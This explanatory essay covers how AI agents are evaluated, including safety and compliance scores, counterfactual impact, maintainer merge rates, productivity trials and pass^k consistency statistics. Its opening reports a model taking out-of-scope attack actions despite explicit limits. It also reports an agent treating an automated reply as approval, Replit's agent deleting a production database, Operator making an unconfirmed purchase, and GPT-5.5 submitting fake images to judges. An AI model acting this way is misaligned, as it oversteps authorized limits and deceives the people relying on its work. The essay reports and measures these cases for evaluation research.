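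The new test also addressed a possible excuse for the agents in July, that nobody had told them what was off limits. AISI changed the instructions to limit the agents to a list of local systems and rule out everything else. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack, according to Help Net Security. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. It also often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

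The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. If it treated the targets as fictional, the rate in real use could be much lower than 29.2 percent. But the model still broke the evaluation's instructions, and a company can't rely on an agent that keeps to its limits only when it is sure the situation is real. AISI has since extended the work to 100 simulated scenarios and eight models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

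OpenAI found the opposite difference between the two newer models in its own tests of web browsing and professional computer work. GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or get around controls. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were different and AISI had removed safeguards designed to block the attacks. A model can be more careful with ordinary office work and more aggressive when it is stuck on a hard cyber problem, so neither comparison shows how the models would behave in the other setting.

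### Scoring how often and how badly

Pass rates also don't show how much damage a failed run does. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that both score 0, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of a project's code.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) begins with real cases of this kind. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A few months earlier, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and the agent spent $31.43 on a grocery order without asking him to confirm it.

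To measure such behaviour, they first define a set of constraints. For the airline tasks, the agent must block unauthorized changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, verify identities and resist customers who try to talk it out of the policy. A judging model reads each run and notes any violations. The compliance score is the share of the $N$ runs without one:

$$S_{\text{comp}} = \frac{\text{runs with no violation}}{N}$$

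Each run with a violation gets a severity $w$ of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). If a run has several violations, only the worst one counts. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity among these runs:

$$S_{\text{harm}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[w \mid \text{violation}]$$

Higher is better for both scores. The overall safety score follows the classical definition of risk as probability times severity:

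$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

Suppose the airline's agent breaks a constraint in 10 of 100 runs. Eight of the violations are low severity, one is medium and one is high. The agent's compliance score is 0.90. The average severity is $(8 \times 0.25 + 0.5 + 1)/10 = 0.35$, so its harm score is 0.65. Its safety score is $1 - 0.10 \times 0.35 = 0.965$.

The product is simply the average severity over all the runs, if runs without a violation count as zero. This causes trouble when violations are rare but disastrous. Take an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and in the hundredth deletes the airline's whole database. Its compliance score is 0.99 and its harm score is 0, the worst possible. Its safety score is

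$$1 - 0.01 \times 1 = 0.99$$

An agent with four low-severity violations in 100 runs gets the same score, since $1 - 0.04 \times 0.25$ is also 0.99. Giving minor violations less weight could separate the two agents. Different weights couldn't lower the score of the agent that deletes the database, because the deletion already has the maximum severity of 1.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so that an agent can't make up for a severe violation by doing well elsewhere. This seems right for a refund desk, where a single disaster would probably be enough to make the airline switch the agent off. If the rate stays at 1 percent, the airline should expect about 100 disasters over the next ten thousand customers.

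A separate score can still miss rare violations. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each, or 130 runs per model. If an agent had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in each run, it would have about a 27 percent chance of causing none in 130 runs ($0.99^{130} \approx 0.27$).

Of the 14 models tested, released between early 2024 and late 2025, the most recent broke far fewer constraints, and high-severity violations were rare among the leading models. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and comparing databases would catch many of these.

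Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses of Replit's assistant and Operator before release. That claim is easier to make in hindsight, because a test can expose an agent that deletes databases only if it includes a database worth protecting and a situation in which the agent is likely to delete it.

In one example of a hard constraint, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, after internal tests. According to Eastern Eye, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization and for telling users accurately what it had done.

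## From a passed check to a useful effect in the world

An agent can pass its check and follow every rule without making much difference to anyone. Suppose the airline's billing system automatically refunds every passenger on a cancelled flight within ten days. Ms Okafor would have received her $180 anyway, so the agent only got it to her sooner. The grader still returns a 1, because it compares the database with a goal state and not with what would have happened without the agent.

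The effect of an agent is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome for customer $i$ with the agent and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome without it, the effect on that customer is

$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

A customer either deals with the agent or doesn't, so evaluators can't observe both outcomes for the same person. They have to estimate an average effect by comparing groups.

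### Counting what the agent changed

Suppose 1,000 customers contact the airline in a week. The agent closes 600 of the contacts and passes the other 400 to staff, so the manager reports a resolution rate of 60 percent. But 80 of the 600 customers later phone or email about the same problem, which leaves 520 contacts that staff never have to handle. Without the agent, 200 of the 1,000 problems would have resolved themselves, because an automatic refund arrived or the customer found the answer on the website. The effect is

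$$(600 - 80) - 200 = 320$$

Staff handle 480 contacts with the agent and would have handled 800 without it.

This is the effect on the staff's workload. The effect on customers may be much smaller, since the staff would have helped most of those 320 people. If they would have helped all of them equally well, the agent solved no additional problems, although it may have solved the same problems faster. The effect is not well defined until the airline decides which outcome it cares about and what the alternative to the agent is.

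It also needs a way to find out about the 200. Comparing this week with a week before the agent arrived could mislead, because a storm may have cancelled more flights in one of those weeks. It would be better to assign customers at random to the agent or the old system. With 1,000 customers in each group, counts of 520 and 200 would give an estimated effect of 32 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 28 to 36.

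### What a customer's silence means

The count of 600 depends on how the airline defines a resolution. Suppose it buys the agent from a vendor that charges per resolution, and their contract defines a contact as resolved if the agent doesn't pass it to staff and the customer doesn't write back within 24 hours.

This definition counts silence as satisfaction. Ms Okafor may be silent because she is content, but she may also have given up, phoned instead, or decided to wait, because a card refund can take days to arrive. If the agent had mistakenly recorded a cash refund, she would discover the error long after the vendor had billed the airline for solving her problem.

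If 150 of the 600 customers confirm that the agent solved their problem, and 80 of the 450 who don't reply return through another channel, the airline has no information about the other 370. The agent has solved between 150 and 520 problems. Phoning a random sample of those 370 customers would narrow the range. If 20 out of 100 say they gave up, about 74 of the 370 problems are probably still unsolved. The staff's workload has fallen by 320 whether or not their problems were solved, because a customer who gives up saves the staff as much time as one who gets a refund.

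Paying for each resolution also gives the vendor a reason to make staff harder to reach. Waiting longer before counting a resolution, and checking phone and email records for the same customer, would make the count more accurate, but it still wouldn't show how many customers would have been fine without the agent.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

In software, a person often decides whether finished work is good enough to use. In open-source projects, maintainers review each proposed change and either merge it or ask for revisions. For its study of SWE-bench repairs, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 tasks and five models, and decided whether they would merge each one. METR did not tell them whether a model or a person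 had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Some rejections of AI patches must therefore reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing, so METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a merge rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent.

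The merge rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the score from the benchmark's hidden tests before the correction, and 24.2 points below it afterward, with a standard error of 2.7. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58 percent of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the correction.

The correction relies on only 47 human fixes, and METR's intervals leave out the resulting uncertainty. With a sample that small, the true human rate could plausibly be between 54 and 80 percent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. When METR converts the results to time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for either figure to be precise.

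The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If a patch passes but leaves the bug in place, the pass is false, and better tests could catch it. A badly written patch that works should pass the tests, but the maintainers still have good reason to refuse it because they will have to read and modify that code for years.

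The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR does not conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked under artificial conditions. They had no automated checks to run, and they may have recognized old human fixes, which would make the 68 percent too high and the adjusted gap too large. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in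 September 2025, so the study can't show how large the gap is for current models. METR found some evidence that the merge rate was rising more slowly than the test score, but it depended on which models were included.

Even a mergeable patch may save no time. Suppose a maintainer needs time $w$ to write a fix herself and time $r$ to review an agent's patch, and accepts a share $m$ of the patches. If she tries the agent first and writes her own fix whenever she rejects its patch, she spends $r + (1-m)w$ on average. This is less than $w$ only if

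$$r < mw$$

If she accepts 40 percent of the patches, reviewing one must take less than 40 percent as long as writing the fix.

### Timing developers with and without AI

METR researchers had already measured time savings directly in a randomized trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. They then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools, and defined the effect as

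$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

The developers defined the tasks before the assignment, so they could not inflate the result by splitting one job into several or writing longer code.

The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had shortened them by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers used early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large, demanding projects they knew unusually well. The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The error in the developers' estimates matters more today, because many claims about the benefits of agents still rest on users' own estimates of the time they saved.

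A follow-up that began in August 2025 shows how difficult the comparison has become. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

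METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the developers who expected the most from AI often didn't want to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants withheld certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours either way and one task like that. AI would cut her total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 percent. If she withheld the tenth task, the trial would show no saving.

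METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### How a gain at one stage gets lost at the next

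Finishing a task faster helps the developer, but the company benefits only when the work reaches someone who can use it. Suppose the airline's agent prepares 300 refunds a day, but the one supervisor who must approve each payment can approve only 100. Doubling the agent's speed would lengthen her queue without getting more refunds to customers.

A software company ran into this problem after its chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

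Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of developers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company placed no limits on AI spending, so they expect the effect to be smaller at most other firms.

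The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of reviewers, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is somewhat reassuring, since less human review could have let more defects through. But that measure wouldn't reveal code that works today and will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues found no sign that developers were splitting their work to meet the target, but they caution that their checks do not show what the extra code was worth.

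Companies disagree about whether to remove people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes some that see human review as the obstacle to faster development and others that want people accountable at every step. The company StrongDM's instruction for its own agents is "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

The loss continues after review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared changes in output between developers who adopted AI tools and similarly active developers from a year earlier. Use of all the tools together raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases (packaged versions that users can install) by 30 percent.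 The 30 percent includes no contribution from unsupervised agents, because they could not publish releases themselves.

The gains shrank at nearly every stage, both for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for agents that work alongside the developer:

| Output | Increase with autocomplete | Additional increase with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
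| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate that people's work and AI's output are poor substitutes, so extra code is of little use without extra reviewing, testing and planning. If $g_k$ is the factor by which output rises at stage $k$ and the human work at the next stage stays the same, a simple version of the model with their estimates is

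$$g_{k+1} = \left(0.75\,g_k^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

For autocomplete, $g_1$ is 3.28, since lines of code rose by 228 percent. The formula then gives increases of about 54 percent in files, 30 percent in commits and, after three more steps, 9.1 percent in releases. An unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5 percent, because releases would then depend almost entirely on the human work at the later stages.

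Both studies are observational rather than randomized, and Demirer and colleagues describe their model as highly stylized. Interactive agents did better than the model predicts from lines of code alone, probably because they also help with later stages. The losses may therefore shrink as agents take over more of the process.

More software doesn't necessarily lead to more use of software either. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps became more common overall after mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase, and a larger share of them attracted hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

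### Paid work that people judge

Some benchmarks try to measure useful work more closely by taking tasks from real jobs and having people judge the results. Reviewers for OpenAI's GDPval compare the model's work with a professional's, and a result that is at least as good counts as a success. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses freelance projects such as logos, architectural drawings and data analysis. According to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. Its main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the human's.

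The best automation rate was 2.5 percent in October 2025 and about 16 percent in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the scores from 10 November 2026: 41.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The 240 projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, so the test is much more demanding than a refund request.

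The score also depends on how much the evaluators spend. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, describes a scaffold in which a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. All three models added in July used this scaffold, but Claude Fable 5 had a budget limit of $150 per project, while the others had $50, because its tokens cost more. Its lead over them may partly reflect its larger budget.

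The Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI could replace the human judges. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Using professional software in this way is difficult for the AI judges too.

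"As good as the professional's" can be a stricter standard than "acceptable to a client", since a client with a small budget might accept something worse than the professional's version. A second freelancer would probably not match the first on every project, so a person might score well below 100 percent, as the human fixes did in METR's study.

Even high scores would not show what happens to the work after it is delivered. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could automate a whole profession. For example, the freelance projects exclude conversations with clients, and a client who doesn't yet know what kind of logo she wants may need those conversations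 more than the finished design.

An automation rate of 41 percent also doesn't imply that clients will hire 41 percent fewer freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, and larger budgets for AI-related projects don't prove that AI caused overall demand to grow. Still, clients may respond to cheaper work by asking for more of it, or for something different.

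### Benefits that narrow measures miss

A score can also understate how useful an agent is. The airline's resolution count leaves out the agent's work on the 400 contacts it passes to staff. If the agent has already collected the booking reference and identified the problem, and this saves staff three minutes per contact, they gain 20 hours a week. The 320 contacts that staff no longer handle save about 53 hours at ten minutes each, so the count would miss more than a quarter of the total time saved.

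Measures of developers' time also miss some effects. Some participants in METR's follow-up reported that AI changed the quality of their code or how much documentation and testing they did, which the hours don't reflect. App stores don't cover software that a company writes for its own staff, so Demirer and colleagues could not count useful internal tools, such as a small program that saves one accountant an afternoon every month.

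Economists try to measure such benefits with consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the surplus from generative AI in the United States at an estimated $172 billion a year by early 2026. This figure covers all generative AI and doesn't isolate the benefit from agents.

Another approach is to ask users how much more valuable their work has become. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) distinguished value from speed. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but if the dashboard isn't important, speed increases much more than value. The reverse can happen when AI makes possible an important project that nobody would otherwise have attempted. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median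 estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

These answers may be too high as well. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also reviewed seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

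## What repeated success shows about the same tasks

An agent that refunds Ms Okafor correctly today may fail on the same request tomorrow, because a language model's output is partly random. Evaluators can run the agent several times on each task to estimate how often it will succeed on those tasks under the same conditions.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can generate several programs, test them all and keep one that passes. In customer service each customer gets one attempt, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all $k$ runs succeed.

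If an agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the runs are independent, the two measures for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p_i)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p_i^k$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. Nobody knows $p_i$, so evaluators run the task $n$ times, count $c$ successes and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

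Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. The estimate of pass^k is the share of groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeds. Suppose the airline runs Ms Okafor's refund ten times and the agent succeeds eight times. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47 percent. The estimate of pass@3 is 100 percent because only two runs failed, so every group of three includes at least one success.

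Cubing the observed success rate, which gives 51 percent, is simpler but produces an estimate that is too high on average. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 25 percent. If it is run twice, squaring the observed rate gives 1 a quarter of the time, 0.25 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 37.5 percent. The formula above gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages the correct 25 percent.

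The names pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result for GPT-4o on the shop tasks of Yao and colleagues as 61 percent pass@1 and 25 percent pass@8. The second figure must be pass^8, since eight attempts can't be less likely than one to include a success.

### Two agents that both succeed 80 percent of the time

A steady agent and an erratic agent can both average 80 percent success. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80 percent chance of success on every task.

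| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |
| pass@8 | 80% | Over 99.99% |

For example, if the steady agent fails only on bookings that include an infant, the airline can send those to staff and let the agent handle everything else. The airline can't do this with the erratic agent, because it fails one customer in five whatever they ask. The erratic agent also gives different answers to customers in identical circumstances. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

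The erratic agent is better for some work. Retrying doesn't help the steady agent, but it lets the erratic one finish almost any task, provided that someone can pick out a good result. That may be realistic for code with thorough tests, but not for refunds, because a payment to the wrong card has already gone out by the time anyone checks it.

The difference matters much less if the airline can neither spot the difficult bookings nor retry, because it should then expect about 200 failures per 1,000 customers from either agent.

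Real agents fall between the two. GPT-4o had a mean success rate of 61 percent and a pass^8 of 25 percent. With the same mean, its pass^8 would have been 2 percent if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61 percent if it had gotten the same result every time it tried a given task.

Consistency needs its own measurement because, as the example shows, two agents with the same score can need very different precautions. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be consistent anyway. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but agents are still well short of that on realistic tasks.

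### Why identical runs end differently

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, a small unit of text.

Scores from single passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points for the same agent. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness, did not make the scores steadier, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. In one scaffold, setting the temperature to 0 also lowered the score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, with the same spread between runs.

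Small differences early in a run can grow. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the Django source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to that early difference, which is plausible, though later random choices may also have contributed.

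Their results for two agents show how much a mean can hide:

| | DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | Devstral 2, nano-agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5 | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass^5 | 15.5% | 49.1% |

Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which some of five runs would succeed and others would fail. That share was about 37 percent for DeepSWE-preview and 27 percent for Devstral 2. Neither was among the strongest models available, so the figures may not apply to stronger ones.

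Randomness on this scale also makes small improvements hard to confirm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points between two agents at the usual 5 percent significance level, an evaluator needs to run each agent through the whole benchmark about

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

times, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With the median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, a difference of two points takes nine runs per agent and a difference of one point takes 36. Most papers use one.

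### A consistency score and its correction

Besides the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues ran their 14 models five times on each task from GAIA. In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan published *New Paper*, a post accompanying the first version of the study. It put the models' outcome consistency between 30 and 75 percent.

What those percentages mean depends on a formula that turned out to contain a mistake. For each task, it divided the variance of the verdicts by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. Let $K$ be the number of runs and $\hat{p}$ the share that succeeded. The sample variance of yes-or-no verdicts is $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, and the formula took $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ as the largest possible value. Every task with mixed results therefore scored

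$$1 - \frac{K}{K-1} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five runs, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. Tasks on which all runs agreed scored 1. If $u$ is the share of such tasks, the average score is

$$u - \frac{1-u}{K-1}$$

or the share of unanimous tasks less a constant penalty for each mixed one. In practice the calculation replaced negative values with 0, which removed the penalty and left $u$. The published range therefore means that all five runs agreed on 30 to 75 percent of tasks. That is a useful thing to know, but it isn't the graded scale that Rabanser and colleagues had intended.

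Four readers noticed the problem, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. The final version of the paper scores each task as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ and averages the results. With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

The tracker now covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their outcome consistency ranges from 55 to 87 percent. These scores are not good evidence that agents have become more consistent, because giving mixed tasks 0.36 instead of 0 could by itself raise a score from 30 to 55 percent, or from 75 to 84 percent. Princeton also closed several ways for agents to reach GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them, and an agent that looks up the answer every time would be very consistent. According to Princeton, the newest models are clearly more accurate, but their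 overall reliability has improved much less.

The corrected score also needs some care because it rewards consistent failure, as a measure of consistency probably should. With enough runs, an agent with a 5 percent chance of success on every task would score 0.81, while one with an 80 percent chance would score only 0.36. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7 percent of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. This scoring may partly explain why smaller models often look at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that larger models have more ways to solve a task.

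Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected score on a task is

$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

so an agent that succeeds half the time at random gets 0.20 on average instead of 0. Princeton chose this version deliberately, to describe the runs it observed and not to estimate a long-run rate. But it means that scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable, a problem that the estimator of pass^k doesn't have.

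### Longer tasks and stricter thresholds

Khanal and colleagues gave ten open models 396 tasks that take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours, and ran each task three times. With a standard scaffold, average success fell from 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks to 52.1 percent on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air was best on the shortest tasks, with 94.9 percent, but fell below DeepSeek V3 on the longest, with 66.7 percent against 79.8 percent.

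The type of work mattered as well as its length. As tasks got longer, average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but hardly changed on document processing, where a job that takes a person 45 minutes or more may need only four to eight tool calls.

The paper also reports that the strongest models' results vary over twice as much on long tasks as on short ones, and calls this a sign of capability. The measure behind this claim is the variance across tasks, so it doesn't show whether repeated runs of one task agree. It also follows almost entirely from the success rates. GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 90.7 percent of the shorter half of the tasks and 72.7 percent of the longer half. Since the variance of a yes-or-no result is $p(1-p)$, we would expect a ratio of

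$$\frac{0.727 \times 0.273}{0.907 \times 0.093} \approx 2.35$$

and the paper reports 2.37.

Time horizons shorten as the required success rate rises. METR's early estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, were 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. For the agent with a two-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 1, whose 80 percent horizon was 30 minutes, the same curve gives about 6 minutes at 95 percent and just over a minute at 99 percent. These last two figures are rough, because a few faulty tasks can distort the curve where success is nearly certain.

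An 80 percent horizon also does not distinguish between an agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of each task of that length and one that always succeeds on four tasks out of five and never on the fifth. Khanal and colleagues make the same point about the 50 percent horizon. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can show which is true of an agent.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the airline's agent passes every run in a test. If it fails at a rate $q$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $q$ at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

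$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The approximation is good for large $n$ and a little too high for small $n$.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. An agent that succeeds in all five runs could still fail that task nearly half the time. It may be much more reliable than that, but five successes alone don't show it.

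To show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the airline needs 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 4,740 runs if one fails. Requiring a perfect record also rules out some good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need success rates between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before unpredictable failures stop mattering. Showing that an agent meets the upper figure would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per run, so at that price the test would cost around $1,500. Leading models on long tasks cost far more, and a new model or prompt means starting the count again. The limits of the test are often a bigger obstacle than cost, since the resulting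 bound on the failure rate covers only failures that the grader can detect and assumes that the runs are independent.

### Ten runs of one task

Runs of the same task tend to end the same way, because some tasks are harder for the agent than others. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this tendency as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for the steady agent and 0 for the erratic one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting it as a measure of how stable an evaluation is.

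If an evaluator runs $T$ tasks $m$ times each, the results say as much about the wider set of tasks as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Tm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs, each on a new task. For 100 tasks run ten times each with a correlation of 0.5, this is $1000/5.5$, or about 182. Running the same 100 tasks more often helps very little, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $T/\rho$, which is 200. A thousand different tasks run once each would count as 1,000.

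A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. If tasks don't influence each other, the variance between passes through a benchmark of $N$ tasks with mean success $\bar{p}$ is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})(1-\rho)}{N}$$

DeepSWE-preview had a mean of 34.4 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.5. This figure is rough because the standard deviation comes from only ten passes.

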